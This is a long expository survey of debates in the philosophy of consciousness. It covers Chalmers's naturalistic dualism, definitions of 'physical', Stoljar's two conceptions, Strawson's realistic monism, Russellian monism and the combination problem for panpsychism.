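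The exception is less arbitrary than Chalmers suggests, though. In Kripke's other cases we identify something by its effects on us, but we do not identify an ache that way. It would not be very strange if a principle drawn from Kripke's other cases failed for cases like aches. This is a reason to doubt the premise, but type-B materialists also need a reason to believe the identity.

Chalmers says that if someone insists on calling the basic principles identities, he will eventually stop arguing, because the resulting theory would have the same structure as his own. Scientists would indeed look for the principles and use them in the same way. But identities and laws have different implications for causation. If the ache is a brain state, it moves the woman's arm, whereas if a law merely connects the ache to a brain state, the ache may not move her arm.

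### Laws for experience

Chalmers cites charge as a precedent for adding experience to the basic features of the world. Psychophysical laws would then determine which physical systems have experiences and what those experiences are like. He compares his view with physics because he expects these laws to be few and simple. He calls the view an "innocent version of dualism", since it involves no souls and contradicts nothing in physics.

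The philosopher Eugene Mills objected that Chalmers's proposal does not solve the hard problem, because it only records which brain states go with which experiences. Chalmers answered that Newton could have just recorded how long apples take to fall from various heights. Instead, he explained the falls by a simple law of gravity. Newton did not explain why the law holds, but we still think he explained why apples fall. Chalmers calls the problem of deriving consciousness from physics alone the "impossible problem".

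The comparison shows what the laws would be for, but Newton's law also predicts times and distances that anyone can measure. Chalmers concedes that nobody can directly observe another person's experience, so researchers must rely on their own experience and on what others tell them. He thinks this is enough to begin with and that they can choose between theories partly by simplicity, though some questions may stay open.

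In 2015 Chalmers told Horgan that a "consciousness meter", which one could point at a person, a dog or a flower to find out what it was experiencing, would be a huge advance. It would supply the data for a partly mathematical theory. Without one, researchers have to trust their observers, much as Fechner did. Chalmers expected philosophers to go on arguing about whether consciousness is fundamental even if they had such a meter.

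### Structural coherence

Chalmers proposed three principles that might belong to such a theory. He thinks the first two describe regularities that basic laws would have to explain, and are not basic laws themselves.

The principle of structural coherence connects the structure of experience with the structure of what Chalmers calls awareness, the information in the brain that is directly available for controlling behaviour and, in people, for making reports. Colours as we see them vary in hue, saturation and brightness. The visual system also analyses light along three axes, so the three-dimensional space of colour experiences matches a three-dimensional space of information. Likewise, a stronger emotion has a greater effect on what the brain does next.

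Chalmers holds that, in general, any difference someone experiences corresponds to a difference they could in principle report. Scientists could therefore use facts about the brain to infer the structure of an experience. They might learn how a bat's experiences resemble and differ from one another, even if they never learned what those experiences are like.

Psychologists had proposed similar principles since the nineteenth century, and few of Chalmers's critics objected to structural coherence. In a familiar example, someone's experiences of red and green are swapped while all the similarities and differences among experiences stay the same. This would change the experiences without changing their structure. With structural coherence, as with Russell's principle that different effects have different causes, we can therefore infer a pattern but not the qualities that have it.

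### Organisational invariance

According to the principle of organisational invariance, two systems with the same detailed pattern of causes and effects among their parts have the same kind of experience, whatever the parts are. If engineers could replace each of the woman's neurons with a silicon chip that responded to its neighbours in the same way, her arm would ache as before.

Chalmers defends this by supposing it is false. Suppose two systems have the same organisation, one made of neurons and the other of silicon, and the first sees red where the second sees blue. Engineers could turn the first into the second by gradually replacing its neurons with silicon. If they did this in eleven equal steps, they would replace less than a tenth of the system at each step. But the steps together change the experience from red to blue, so at least one must account for a substantial part of the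 change.

Just before that step, the engineers could instead install the silicon circuit beside the neurons, with a switch that determines which of the two is in use. Flipping the switch should noticeably change the person's experience, and flipping it back and forth should make the colours dance before their eyes. Yet the person cannot notice anything, because the organisation stays the same, and any thought such as "something strange just happened" would require a difference in the processing. Chalmers finds it coherent but quite implausible that an attentive person could miss such changes, and compares it with the idea that the world began five minutes ago. He concludes that the experiences of the two systems do not differ.

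Some commentators doubted that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers regards this as an open question, since his principle applies only if such a chip is possible.

He also predicted that if surgeons ever made such replacements, people would soon accept the principle, because the patients would insist that nothing had changed. But patients with the same organisation would insist on this whether or not anything had changed, so their reports would not test the principle. Its support has to come from the claim that we notice large changes in our experience. The evidence for that claim comes from cases in which the brain also changes, and someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue could reasonably doubt that the claim holds for the switch.

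Chalmers has called this view nonreductive functionalism. Functionalists identify experience with a certain organisation, whereas he holds that a law of nature connects the two.

### The double aspect of information

Chalmers's only candidate for a basic law concerns information. He used the word roughly as the engineer Claude Shannon did in 1948, for a set of possible states that differ from one another. Information exists physically when the differences between a system's states can have effects further along a causal path. For example, a switch has two states, and which one it is in determines whether a lamp is on.

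The colour example suggested to Chalmers that the same set of differences can exist in both the brain's processing and experience. He proposed that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect. This could explain structural coherence, because both aspects would have the same structure. It would also explain why consciousness depends on a system's organisation rather than its material, because two systems with the same organisation contain the same information.

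The proposal partly meets Smart's objection that a basic law connecting sensations with billions of neurons would be unlike any other law. Chalmers agreed that fundamental laws about complex organisation would be as odd as fundamental laws about telephones. Information, by contrast, is simple and found everywhere. But critics noted that it is also rather abstract, and it is not obvious that a law of physics could depend on it. Chalmers took some encouragement from the physicist John Wheeler, who had suggested that physics itself is based on information.

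If all information has a phenomenal aspect, then a thermostat might have an extremely simple experience. Chalmers did not find this absurd, since most fundamental properties are widespread. The claim could instead be limited to certain kinds of information, but he had no condition for picking them out. In 1997 he said that the proposal was more likely than not to be wrong.

The double-aspect principle is also far from being a law like Coulomb's, which gives the force between any two charges at any distance. The principle does not specify which information in a brain has a phenomenal aspect, or which feeling goes with which state, so no one can use it to calculate how much an arm will ache. Chalmers himself called it "more of an idea than a theory".

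### Interaction, no effect or inner nature

If experience is fundamental, a theory has to explain how it relates to a physical world that seems to be causally closed. Chalmers discusses three main answers, which he calls types D, E and F.

Type-D dualists deny that the physical world is causally closed. They think experience affects matter, so psychophysical laws run in both directions. The most common objection was once that two such different things could not influence each other. Chalmers answers that Newton found no mechanism connecting two masses either, and that basic laws never come with one. The more serious objection is that physics leaves no room for such an influence. Chalmers replies that no experiment has ruled it out and that physicists could add another force to the four they recognise. Quantum mechanics may be more promising, since conscious observation might be what collapses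 a quantum state during measurement.

Type-E dualists are epiphenomenalists, who accept closure and hold that the woman's ache plays no part in moving her arm. Chalmers finds this odd but consistent with the evidence. We infer that aches cause certain movements because the aches regularly precede them, but we would see the same pattern if brain activity caused both. Evolution is not an obstacle either, because natural selection could favour certain brains and the psychophysical laws would supply the experiences that go with them.

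James's puzzle about why harmful things hurt remains. On the epiphenomenalist view, the laws might have connected the brain state produced by a burn with a pleasant feeling, and everyone would have behaved the same way. Chalmers admits that the close match between our experiences and our behaviour and reports seems lucky. He suggests that the actual laws may somehow be the most natural ones, but says epiphenomenalists have yet to show this.

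Type-F monists, following Russell and Maxwell, suppose that experience, or something that makes it up, fills the physical roles. This gives experience a causal role while keeping physics closed. Chalmers finds this the most elegant of the three views, but thinks it has serious difficulty explaining how the tiny experiences of particles could add up to a human one. Some Russellians try to avoid this by supposing that experience underlies only large-scale processes, such as the activity of neurons. Chalmers replies that if closed laws already govern the particles, experience at the larger scale would make no causal difference.

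He also lists two positions that do not fit his scheme well. The first is that experiences and physical events both cause our actions, and either would be enough on its own. The second, which he calls type I, is that the physical world consists of the experiences of observers.

Interactionists do not easily escape the worry that experience itself has no effects. The neuroscientist John Eccles proposed that mental units called psychons act on the brain. A physicist could describe everything psychons do without mentioning experience, just as physicists describe electrons. We can then imagine a world in which something else plays the same role and nobody feels anything. An interactionist would reply that psychons consist entirely of experience, so without experience nothing would be left to cause the effects. Chalmers finds this reasonable, but notes that a Russellian can say the same about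 electrons without denying the causal closure of physics. Interactionism therefore has no special advantage in giving experience a causal role, though it may avoid the problem of how tiny experiences combine.

### Why people say that they are conscious

The woman's zombie twin would say that her arm ached, and a zombie Chalmers would write papers about the hard problem, for the same physical reasons as the real one. If epiphenomenalism is true, the real Chalmers's experience plays no part in causing what he says about it. Critics argue that then he could not know he was conscious, because knowing about something usually requires that it affect one's beliefs.

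Chalmers answers that our connection with our own experience is closer than a causal one. When the woman thinks about *this* ache, the ache is part of the thought, so nothing has to carry information from one to the other. Her zombie twin lacks the ache, so she cannot have the same thought, even though she says the same words. The ache itself, rather than her report of it, justifies the woman's belief. A listener would have no better reason to believe the woman than her twin.

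This is a good answer to the claim that epiphenomenalists cannot know about their own experience, but it does less to explain why people talk about experience. A complete physical account of why Chalmers wrote his books would not mention experience, so he would have written them whether or not he was conscious. It would then be a coincidence that what he wrote was true. Type F makes this less of a coincidence, because experience would drive the processes that lead to speech. But if something without experience could fill the same roles, the same words would result.

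Type-A materialists argue from this that if we can explain why people believe they have experiences which physics cannot explain, we no longer need to suppose that the belief is true. Chalmers has since taken up the question of why we think there is a hard problem, which he calls the meta-problem of consciousness. In 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, a 2019 interview, he described one possible explanation. A designer might let an artificial system tell red from green directly, without giving it a detailed model of its own camera. When asked how it knew, the system could say only that one thing seemed red and the other green, and it might come to believe that it had special inner qualities.

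Something similar might be true of us. Chalmers finds the idea fascinating but does not think it can be right, because we would still have the experiences as well as the beliefs. In his view, explaining the beliefs removes an outside observer's reason to think there is anything more, but each of us still has a reason from our own case. An opponent will say that this remaining reason is one more belief to explain.

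### Chalmers's changing views

In 1995 Chalmers wrote that physical laws seem to form a closed system, and in *The Conscious Mind* he set interaction aside, partly because it conflicted with physics. By 2002 he had changed his mind about that reason, calling his earlier argument "much too glib". He remarked that philosophers were rejecting interaction because of physics, while physicists were rejecting a role for consciousness in quantum mechanics for philosophical reasons.

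Chalmers thought that his three other reasons for rejecting interaction still had some force. To make an interesting difference to behaviour, experience might have to break the probabilities of quantum mechanics. Type F seemed to offer the same benefits without denying closure. And it was unclear that an influence on quantum events would be the kind of influence we think our experiences have. He was still not especially inclined to accept interaction, but gave some credence to each of types D, E and F. He found type F the most appealing, though largely on aesthetic grounds, and he was unsure how much weight these should carry.

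In 2013 Chalmers set out an argument for panpsychism in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*. Two years later he told Horgan that he was "somewhat agnostic" about whether consciousness has a causal role in the physical world. He also worked with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen on the idea that consciousness collapses quantum states, and became less confident in it as a result. He told 80,000 Hours that this happens with every theory of consciousness he studies closely, so he is most likely to accept one he has not been thinking about. He then gave 30 per cent to panpsychism, 30 per cent to dualism, 10 per cent to the view that consciousness is an illusion, and 30 per cent to something else.

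Chalmers's more recent statements are less exact. Mind Matters quotes a September 2024 video in which he divides his credence between two forms of dualism, one in which consciousness is a fundamental property and another in which it also belongs to a fundamental self. In a 2026 podcast with the broadcaster Chris Hayes, transcribed by the GitHub user ry (2026) in *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*, he gave no new figures but said there was still no convincing materialist explanation of experience. He added that so much of human behaviour can be explained without mentioning consciousness that we do not really understand what we need it for.

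## Widening the meaning of "physical", 1998 to 2016

Chalmers's zombie argument concludes that either physicalism is false or experience depends on whatever fills the roles that physicists describe. Whether someone who accepts the second option can still be a physicalist depends on what "physical" means, and the word is harder to define than it seems.

Hempel's dilemma tells against the two obvious definitions, by current physics, which is incomplete, and by a finished physics, which might include minds.

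If an electron's charge had a phenomenal quiddity, a very simple feeling would make the electron repel other electrons. Whether that feeling counts as a physical property depends on the definition of "physical".

### Three definitions and one electron

On a common definition, a property is physical if physical theories describe that sort of property. Physicists describe how strongly one electron repels another, but their theories have no term for a feeling, so any feeling an electron has is not physical. But if physicists later add such feelings to their theory, the feelings will become physical, and the definition again faces Hempel's dilemma.

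Smart and David Lewis kept the definition by accepting the first half of the dilemma, since they thought it reasonable to believe that current physics is complete in the respects that matter. Daniel Stoljar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism, objects with the example of impetus, a quality that, according to a medieval theory, a thrower gives to a stone and that keeps it moving. The theory is false, but if it had been true, impetus would have been a physical property. So "physical" cannot simply mean "described by the physics that happens to be true".

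Another approach is to specify which theories count as physical, for instance by listing examples such as Newtonian physics and quantum mechanics and including whatever resembles them. Davies (2023), in *Let's Get 'Physical'*, objects that Aristotle's physics and Alfred North Whitehead's philosophy both involve purposes, and that nobody can leave them off the list without already having some idea of what is physical.

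Other philosophers restrict the vocabulary, so that a theory is physical only if it can be stated in terms of logic, mathematics, cause and law. On this definition, no revision of physics could bring in feelings. Stoljar finds this too strict, because physicists also talk about mass, energy and electrons, and he doubts that anyone could express all of that in so few terms. Newman's objection to Russell is another reason for doubt, at least about a vocabulary limited to logic and mathematics.

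Frank Jackson defended a different definition in 1998, by which time he had given up his argument about Mary. On this definition, a property is physical if it is the sort found in typical physical objects, such as rocks and planets, or in their constituents. Rocks contain electrons, so if electrons have feelings, those feelings count as physical.

Many people object that this definition makes physicalism too easy to satisfy, because physicalism would count as true even if rocks turned out to be as conscious as we are. Stoljar replies that any definition by example has the same problem. Someone might define red as the colour of blood and similar things, but a person who thought that blood was green would be wrong about blood, not about red. Defining by example works only if the examples are roughly what we take them to be. This is a fair defence, but it makes the definition useless for our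 electron, because the dispute is about whether electrons are what we take them to be.

Davies adds that someone has to draw up the list of examples. If it includes people, consciousness is physical by definition, and if it leaves them out, whoever wrote it was already relying on an idea of the physical.

The remaining definition, which philosophers call the *via negativa*, works by exclusion. In its simplest form, it says that the physical is whatever is not mental. This would count the vitalists' life force as physical, though they believed it was neither mental nor physical. It also rules out identifying pain with the firing of C-fibres, since pain would then be both mental and physical. Barbara Montero and David Papineau defended the general approach in 2005, and in 2006 Jessica Wilson gave it a narrower form that avoids the problem about pain. On her account, a physical property can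 be mental as long as it is not fundamental. C-fibres depend on simpler things, so an identity theorist can still call pain physical. The electron's feeling is both fundamental and mental, so it is not physical, even if future physics includes it.

Defining "physical" to exclude the fundamentally mental probably comes closest to capturing what most physicalists want to deny. Stoljar objects that a world whose fundamental properties were both mental and physical is far-fetched but not impossible, so a definition should not rule it out. According to Closer to Truth's *Montero's Incomplete Post-Physicalism*, Montero responds to such difficulties by asking how the mind fits into a world that is entirely nonmental at its most fundamental level, instead of how it fits into a physical world.

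### Stoljar's two conceptions

*Two Conceptions of the Physical* (Stoljar 2001) kept two definitions of "physical". Stoljar called the properties that physical theories describe t-physical, and the properties that a full account of physical objects would require o-physical. As the philosophy blogger exapologist (2008) explains in *Conceivability Arguments for Dualism, Part I*, t-physical properties all concern what things are disposed to do and how they are related, while o-physical properties belong to things in themselves. For example, an electron's tendency to repel other electrons is t-physical, and whatever about the electron gives it this tendency is o-physical.

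Stoljar used the distinction to reconcile four theses that cannot all be true if "physical" has one meaning:

1. If physicalism is true, one could deduce the truths about the mind from the physical truths by reasoning alone.
2. One could not deduce them.
3. If physicalism is false, epiphenomenalism is true.
4. Epiphenomenalism is false.

The first two imply that physicalism is false, and the last two that it is true. Jackson and Chalmers had argued for the first, and the stories of Mary and the zombies support the second. Causal closure supports the third, and anyone who thinks that the woman moved her arm because it ached accepts the fourth.

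If "physical" means t-physical, the second thesis is plausible, because facts about what things do seem to leave out how anything feels. But the third thesis is then false. An ache that is not t-physical could still have effects, since it could belong to whatever makes neurons behave as they do.

If "physical" means o-physical, the third thesis is plausible, because an ache that was not part of the nature of physical things would have nothing left to cause. But we no longer have a reason to believe the second thesis, because we don't know what the o-physical properties are and so can't tell what one could deduce from them.

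The same reasoning applies to Mary. If her lectures covered only t-physical facts, she learns something when she sees the tomato, but this shows only that there are other facts. If the lectures also covered the o-physical facts, nobody is in a position to say that she would learn anything.

Stoljar treated the zombie argument similarly in a companion paper, *The conceivability argument and two conceptions of the physical* (2001). As exapologist notes, he used the philosopher James Van Cleve's distinction between weak and strong conceivability. Roughly, something is weakly conceivable if we fail to see that it is impossible, and strongly conceivable if we see that it is possible. A zombie that shares only our t-physical properties may well be possible, but that doesn't threaten a physicalist who believes in o-physical ones. The threat would come from a zombie that also shares our o-physical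 properties, but we know nothing about those properties, so it is hard to claim that such a zombie is more than weakly conceivable.

Stoljar thus needs no special exception for consciousness, unlike the type-B materialists Chalmers criticized for making one. He can agree that a complete physical description would let an ideal reasoner deduce the ache. But he has no example of an o-physical fact from which any part of the ache would follow.

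### Nagel's four premises

Thomas Nagel had already argued that matter must have properties that physicists do not describe. He began his essay *Panpsychism* (1979) by observing that any matter can become part of a living thing. Matter from the sun, or from another galaxy, could nourish grass on earth. A cow could eat the grass, a pregnant woman could drink the cow's milk, and some of the matter would end up in her child's brain.

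He also held that mental states are not physical properties and do not follow from them, but are still properties of the organism, since there is no soul to have them. His last premise was that nothing truly emerges in complex systems, meaning that every property of a whole, apart from its relations to other things, derives from the properties of its parts and their effects on one another, as a diamond's shape and weight derive from its atoms. If mental states also derive from the parts of an organism, but not from their physical properties, the parts must have nonphysical properties too. Since any matter can become part of an organism, all matter must have them.

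A dualist like Chalmers would reject the premise about emergence and say that basic laws connect certain brain states with experiences. Nagel considered this reply and thought it left mental states without a causal explanation. In his view, a true cause makes its effect happen, and a regular connection between brain states and aches is at best evidence of such a cause.

Nagel also had his own account of "physical". Physicists add properties to their list by inferring them to explain what they already know about, as they did with mass, charge and, more recently, the strangeness and charm of particles. He thought nobody would ever have a reason to infer a feeling from physical observations alone. Someone who concludes from a drought that the rain god is angry is relying on knowledge of human motives, not on physics. By this test our electron's feeling is not physical. Nagel allowed that explanations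 of mind and matter might lead back to the same properties. These would be neither mental nor physical, as a neutral monist would expect, but he was willing to call even this view panpsychism.

But he did not believe the conclusion. He suggested adding panpsychism to the list of "mutually incompatible and hopelessly unacceptable" solutions to the mind-body problem. He thought the weakest premise was that mental states belong to the organism, although he could find nothing better for them to belong to.

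### Strawson's real physicalism

The British philosopher Galen Strawson drew much the same conclusion from similar premises, but he welcomed it and called it physicalism. In *Realistic Monism*, Strawson (2006) argues that experience is physical because it is real, and everything real and concrete is physical. He contrasts this view with "physicSalism", his name for the belief that physicists' terms can capture the whole nature of concrete things. He thinks physicSalism amounts to denying that experience exists.

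Strawson explains "physical" by pointing at examples, as Jackson did, but his examples include experiences as well as tables and chairs. Davies warns against such a list, which makes consciousness physical by definition. Strawson admits that his use of the word is in one sense vacuous and says he doesn't mind. When critics doubted that his position deserved even the name "monism", he offered to call it "?-ism".

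Most physicalists assume that the ultimate constituents of matter are wholly non-experiential, in which case experience must emerge when these constituents combine in brains. Strawson accepts that some properties emerge, as the liquidity of water does when its molecules slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice. Likewise, heating a thin layer of oil from below produces a pattern of hexagonal cells, which follows from ordinary laws about the oil's motion. In both cases, shapes, sizes, masses and movements produce only more properties of the same kind.

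Experience is different, because it is assumed to emerge from things that are not experiential at all. Strawson insists that whenever something emerges, something about the things it emerges from must account for it, even if only God could understand what. "Emergence can't be brute," he writes, since brute emergence would be a miracle every time it occurred. He concludes that at least some of the ultimate constituents are already experiential.

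Strawson offers less support for the further claim that all basic constituents are experiential, not just some. He says he would bet a lot against such a deep difference between them. He also uses Eddington's argument that we have no evidence that any matter is non-experiential.

Strawson counts the electron's feeling as physical, whereas Nagel would have denied that it is. They agree on nearly everything else about the electron, including that no physicist could discover the feeling by physical methods. This is some evidence that whether we call the feeling "physical" matters less than it seems.

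### Can experience come from what is not experiential?

Strawson supports his main premise with comparisons. He thinks it absurd that things with no size could make up things with size, or that things outside space could make up space. These examples are awkward because, as he knows, physicists have taken both ideas seriously. He replies that a particle's field takes up space even if the particle doesn't, and he admits that he knows "almost nothing" about whether space could emerge. In the end he appeals to a gut feeling, which he calls an *argumentum a visceris*.

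The main reply is that the premise is true of some non-experiential things but perhaps not of all. In his lecture slides *Panpsychism, Emergence, and Russellian Monism*, Chalmers points out that his argument from structure does not apply to properties that are neither structural nor experiential. We have no concepts for such properties, so it isn't surprising that we can't see how they could make up an ache. Chalmers takes this inability to be a limit on what we can imagine.

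Strawson had anticipated a reply of this kind and thought it merely changed the terms. He asks how matter that is wholly non-experiential could be "proto-experiential", meaning suited to making up experience. But in asking this he repeats his premise, which he himself calls an unargued intuition. The premise is strong against ordinary physicalism because Chalmers's point about structure supports it there, but that point does not support it against panprotopsychism.

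Stoljar accepts Strawson's view that we know much less about matter than we suppose, but makes a sharper criticism in *Underestimating the World*. He argues that Strawson shows at best that the basic elements of the world can combine to yield consciousness, just as they can combine to yield chicken salt. And if we are as ignorant about the physical as Strawson says, we have lost our reason for thinking that consciousness is fundamental, because that reason depended on the assumption that we knew what the physical could and couldn't do.

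Strawson's paper appeared with seventeen commentaries, including one by Smart, nearly fifty years after Smart's own paper on sensations. In *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson* (2006), Smart still held that experiences are brain processes and denied that they have any non-physical properties. He complained that Strawson wanted to make "experience" a basic term of physics, comparing this to theft rather than honest toil. This is not quite fair, since Strawson holds that there is more to neurons than physicists can record. Another commentator, Goff, argued that Strawson faces a form of his own objection, because he has to explain how the experiences of particles give rise to ours, and that step may be just as brute.

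### Narrowly and broadly physical

To avoid arguments about the word "physical", Chalmers distinguished two senses of it. A property is *narrowly* physical if it belongs to the structure and dynamics that physics describes. It is *broadly* physical if it is either narrowly physical or a quiddity underlying narrowly physical properties. The electron's tendency to repel other electrons is physical in both senses, but its feeling is physical only in the broad sense. Chalmers calls the question of whether quiddities are physical "a verbal issue".

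Chalmers divides zombies in the same way. A structural zombie shares all our narrowly physical properties, but the role that mass plays in us may be filled by a different quiddity in the zombie, or by none. A categorical zombie has the same quiddities as well. Chalmers thinks that structural zombies are conceivable but that the zombie argument does not establish that categorical zombies are possible. The zombie argument therefore counts against the claim that consciousness is narrowly physical. The argument from causal closure, which seemed to prove physicalism, shows at most that consciousness is broadly physical. The two arguments no longer conflict, and their joint conclusion is Russellian monism.

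Chalmers illustrates the verbal point with three versions of the view, on the supposition that a certain quiddity fills the role of mass.

| Version | How its holders use the words | Is the quiddity physical? | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | "Mass" names whatever fills the role | Yes | Conceivable but impossible |
| Realisation theory | "Mass" names the role | No | Conceivable and possible |
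| Expansionism | "Physical" covers both roles and what fills them | Yes | Not conceivable |

Holders of the first and third versions would call themselves physicalists, and holders of the second would be dualists. Yet all three believe in the same roles, the same quiddities and the same connections between them. Even causal closure depends on whether quiddities count as physical. Suppose a full account of why the woman's arm moved has to mention the quiddities in her brain. Then the movement had a sufficient physical cause if those quiddities are physical but not otherwise, although nothing about her arm is any different.

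On the identity version, Coulomb's law has always had a term for the electron's feeling, because "charge" refers to it. Knowing this would not help a physicist, since any other quiddity in the same role would give the same force.

### Quiddities that a physicalist might accept

Some philosophers think the dispute over the word "physical" is not merely verbal, because physicalists have a reason to care which properties are fundamental. For Montero, the reason is that mind should have no special place in the making of the world. *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* (Morris 2016) sets out her view before criticising it. Her view rules out fundamental feelings, so a physicalist could not accept the electron with which we began. It also rules out a quiddity without any feeling if its only purpose were to produce consciousness. But quiddities underlie the whole concrete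 world, of which minds are a very small part. If they are not themselves mental, Montero thinks a physicalist has no reason to object to them, and she calls the resulting view "physicalistic through and through".

Derk Pereboom defends physical quiddities by proposing an example. He suggests perfect solidity, an idea he finds in John Locke, as the property that makes things impenetrable. It is not mental, and it resembles properties we already think of as physical. Pereboom thus gives the physicalist a definite candidate, which Stoljar does not. But it is no easier to see why an arrangement of perfectly solid things should ache than why an arrangement of C-fibres should.

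Morris's criticism begins with the Russellian answer to the zombie argument. Many Russellians accept that a world could have the same structure as ours but no experience, either because its quiddities are different or because it has none. If so, Morris argues, the world could have the same structure without our particular quiddities, since others would have given us the same stars, brains and movements. The only difference ours make is that somebody feels something, so in a sense they are specific to experience after all.

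Morris borrows a comparison from Robert Howell, who imagined "schmairs". A schmair is exactly like a chair, except that a zombie who sits on one becomes conscious. A schmair also holds people up, but that does not make it an ordinary piece of furniture. Morris thinks that quiddities of this kind make Russellian monism a borderline case of physicalism at best. Russellians could avoid this conclusion by denying that our structure could exist without our quiddities. They would then have to say that zombies seem possible only because physicists' descriptions leave the quiddities out.

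In *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, Alter and Coleman find a gap in the argument. They accept that our quiddities may not be needed for structure, but deny that producing experience must therefore be what makes them the properties they are. Their own nature may make them what they are, as it does for perfect solidity. Urbain Le Verrier identified Neptune by its effect on the orbit of Uranus, but disturbing Uranus is not part of what it is to be Neptune. Similarly, a philosopher may posit quiddities to account for consciousness even if consciousness is not the quiddities' purpose.

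This is a good answer to the charge that the quiddities are mental in disguise. It does less to answer another of Morris's worries, that their two roles seem unrelated. In an ordinary physicalist's account, the activity that makes up the woman's ache also explains why she moves her arm, and the ache requires nothing extra. If other quiddities would have moved the arm just as well, it is a further fact about our world that its quiddities are of the kind that can make up an ache.

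Morris grants that whether to call such a view physicalism may be partly a matter of stipulation, and that a view is no worse for being nonphysicalist. To that extent Chalmers is right about the word. But two philosophers who used "physical" in the same way could still disagree about whether experience requires something fundamental that nothing else requires.

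## Panpsychism, panprotopsychism and the combination problem, 2006 to 2026

Anyone who believes that electrons have feelings has to explain how those feelings could add up to an ache, whether or not the feelings count as physical. In 2006 Strawson argued that experience cannot come from what is wholly non-experiential, which gave some philosophers a reason to believe in such feelings but did not explain how they combine. In 2013 Chalmers argued that panpsychism could satisfy both physicalists and dualists if that explanation can be found.

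### Chalmers's argument of 2013

For Chalmers, panpsychism is true if, for example, all photons have experiences. It does not require that everything has a mind, so a panpsychist can deny that the number two or the city of Canberra has one.

He arranged his case as thesis, antithesis and synthesis, a pattern often attributed to the philosopher Hegel, though Chalmers gathered that Hegel had dismissed it as simplistic. The thesis is materialism, and the argument for it concerns what experiences cause:

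1. Experiences are causally relevant to physical events.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a full causal explanation in physical terms.
3. If so, whatever is causally relevant to physical events exists wholly in virtue of physical facts.
4. If experiences exist wholly in virtue of physical facts, materialism is true.
5. So materialism is true.

The woman who woke with her arm bent beneath her would accept the first premise, since she thinks the ache made her move. The second premise is causal closure. The third rules out two independent causes, each sufficient alone, every time someone acts on a feeling, but it allows an event to have more than one explanation. When one billiard ball strikes another, we can explain the result by the ball or by the particles in it, and the explanations do not compete, because the ball's motion is nothing over and above the motion of its particles.

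The antithesis is dualism, and the argument for it is the zombie argument. Chalmers thinks people can resist either argument, but that every way of doing so has drawbacks.

For the synthesis, Chalmers supposes that very simple experiences fill the roles of mass, charge and so on, and that the woman's ache consists of such experiences. An experience that fills the role of mass attracts other bodies, and this breaks no law because the attraction is what the law describes. The ache then owes its effects to the simple experiences in it, as a billiard ball owes its effects to its particles.

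Chalmers can therefore keep the premises of both arguments, as long as "physical" has its broad sense in the causal argument and its narrow sense in the zombie argument. If a critic insists on the narrow sense in both, Chalmers could deny that physicists' explanations of the arm's movement are complete. Or he could accept that they are complete but say that they rest on a deeper explanation in terms of experience. The two explanations would then not compete, just as the ball does not compete with its particles.

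This is an attractive way to resolve the conflict for people who find both arguments persuasive. Someone who agrees with Dennett that a careful thinker cannot conceive of a zombie has no conflict to resolve, and therefore no reason of this kind to believe that photons feel anything.

### What an ache is made of

The synthesis works only if the ache consists of something that particles have. Chalmers separates the views that meet this condition from one that does not.

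| View | What the woman's ache is made of | What else it takes to produce the ache |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive panpsychism | Simple experiences that particles in her brain have | Only the right arrangement |
| Emergent panpsychism | Nothing simpler, although particles have experiences too | Laws that produce new experiences in certain conditions |
| Panprotopsychism | Properties of particles that have no feel on their own | Only the right arrangement |

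Suppose God had made all the particles, given them their experiences and arranged them as they are now. Constitutive panpsychists hold that the ache would then already exist, while emergent panpsychists hold that God would still have to add a law that aches occur when particles are arranged this way. The emergent view is close to Chalmers's naturalistic dualism and has the same problem with causation. If the ache is something over and above the particles and their experiences, and the particles already account for the arm's movement, the ache seems to play no part in causing the movement.

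Panprotopsychists avoid this difficulty in the same way as constitutive panpsychists, and they need not believe that photons feel anything. But their view needs a more precise definition, because ordinary physicalists also think that aches consist of things without feelings, such as nerve impulses. Chalmers therefore adds two conditions. The properties that make up experience must not belong to the structure that physicists describe, and someone who knew all about them and their arrangement must be able to work out what the resulting experience is like. These conditions keep the view distinct from physicalism, but they describe the properties only by what they would explain, and nobody can give an uncontroversial example of one.

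### A hundred feelings

William James raised the standard objection in 1890, in *The Principles of Psychology*, against the theory that minds are compounds of tiny grains of mind. He understood why the theory appealed to believers in evolution. If evolution only rearranges what was there at the start, some form of consciousness must have been there too. But he argued that calling this first consciousness very faint would not help, and compared this excuse to that of a girl in a novel who defended having an illegitimate baby by saying that it was a very small one.

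The philosopher Herbert Spencer had offered what looked like evidence for the grains. We hear separate taps when they come at up to about sixteen a second, but a continuous tone when they come faster. Spencer concluded that the tone, which seems simple, consists of many small feelings. James replied that the merging could just as well happen in the nerves, before there is any feeling. A frog's muscle twitches when it receives slow electric shocks but stays contracted when they come quickly. In the same way, many taps might produce one steady process in the brain, which might produce one feeling. James added that if feelings could mix, we could mix a feeling of red with a feeling of green to get a feeling of yellow, which nobody can do.

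He then asked the reader to imagine packing a hundred feelings together as closely as possible. Each would remain what it was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", and ignorant of the others. If a feeling that belonged to the whole group did appear, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a totally new fact. Some curious law might produce it whenever the hundred came together, but nobody could deduce it from them. In his second example, twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

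James's more general reason for his view was that nothing ever really combines. He thought water is just the same atoms in a new position, and its apparently new properties are their joint effects on other things, such as our sense organs. Few philosophers now accept this. But even people who think atoms really do combine to form water find his example persuasive, and Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, tries to explain why.

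In earlier work Goff contrasted feelings with Lego bricks. Seven stacked bricks make a tower, but seven people who each see one colour of the spectrum do not make an eighth who sees white. He later decided that he had misidentified the difference, because someone can also say without contradiction that there are only bricks and no tower. He came to think that the difference is in how well we understand what we are imagining. Our idea of a brick does not tell us what plastic is, so a tower may be unavoidable in ways we cannot see. But Goff thinks that when we attend to a pain, we learn exactly what it is to feel that way, so if we can conceive of a group of feeling beings without a further being who feels, such a group is possible.

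In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers turns the combination problem into a zombie argument. We can apparently conceive of a world in which every particle has the experiences that panpsychists say it has, but no human being feels anything. If such a world is possible, the experiences of particles do not make up ours. Many panpsychists rejected physicalism because zombies are conceivable, so they cannot easily reply that a conceivable world may still be impossible.

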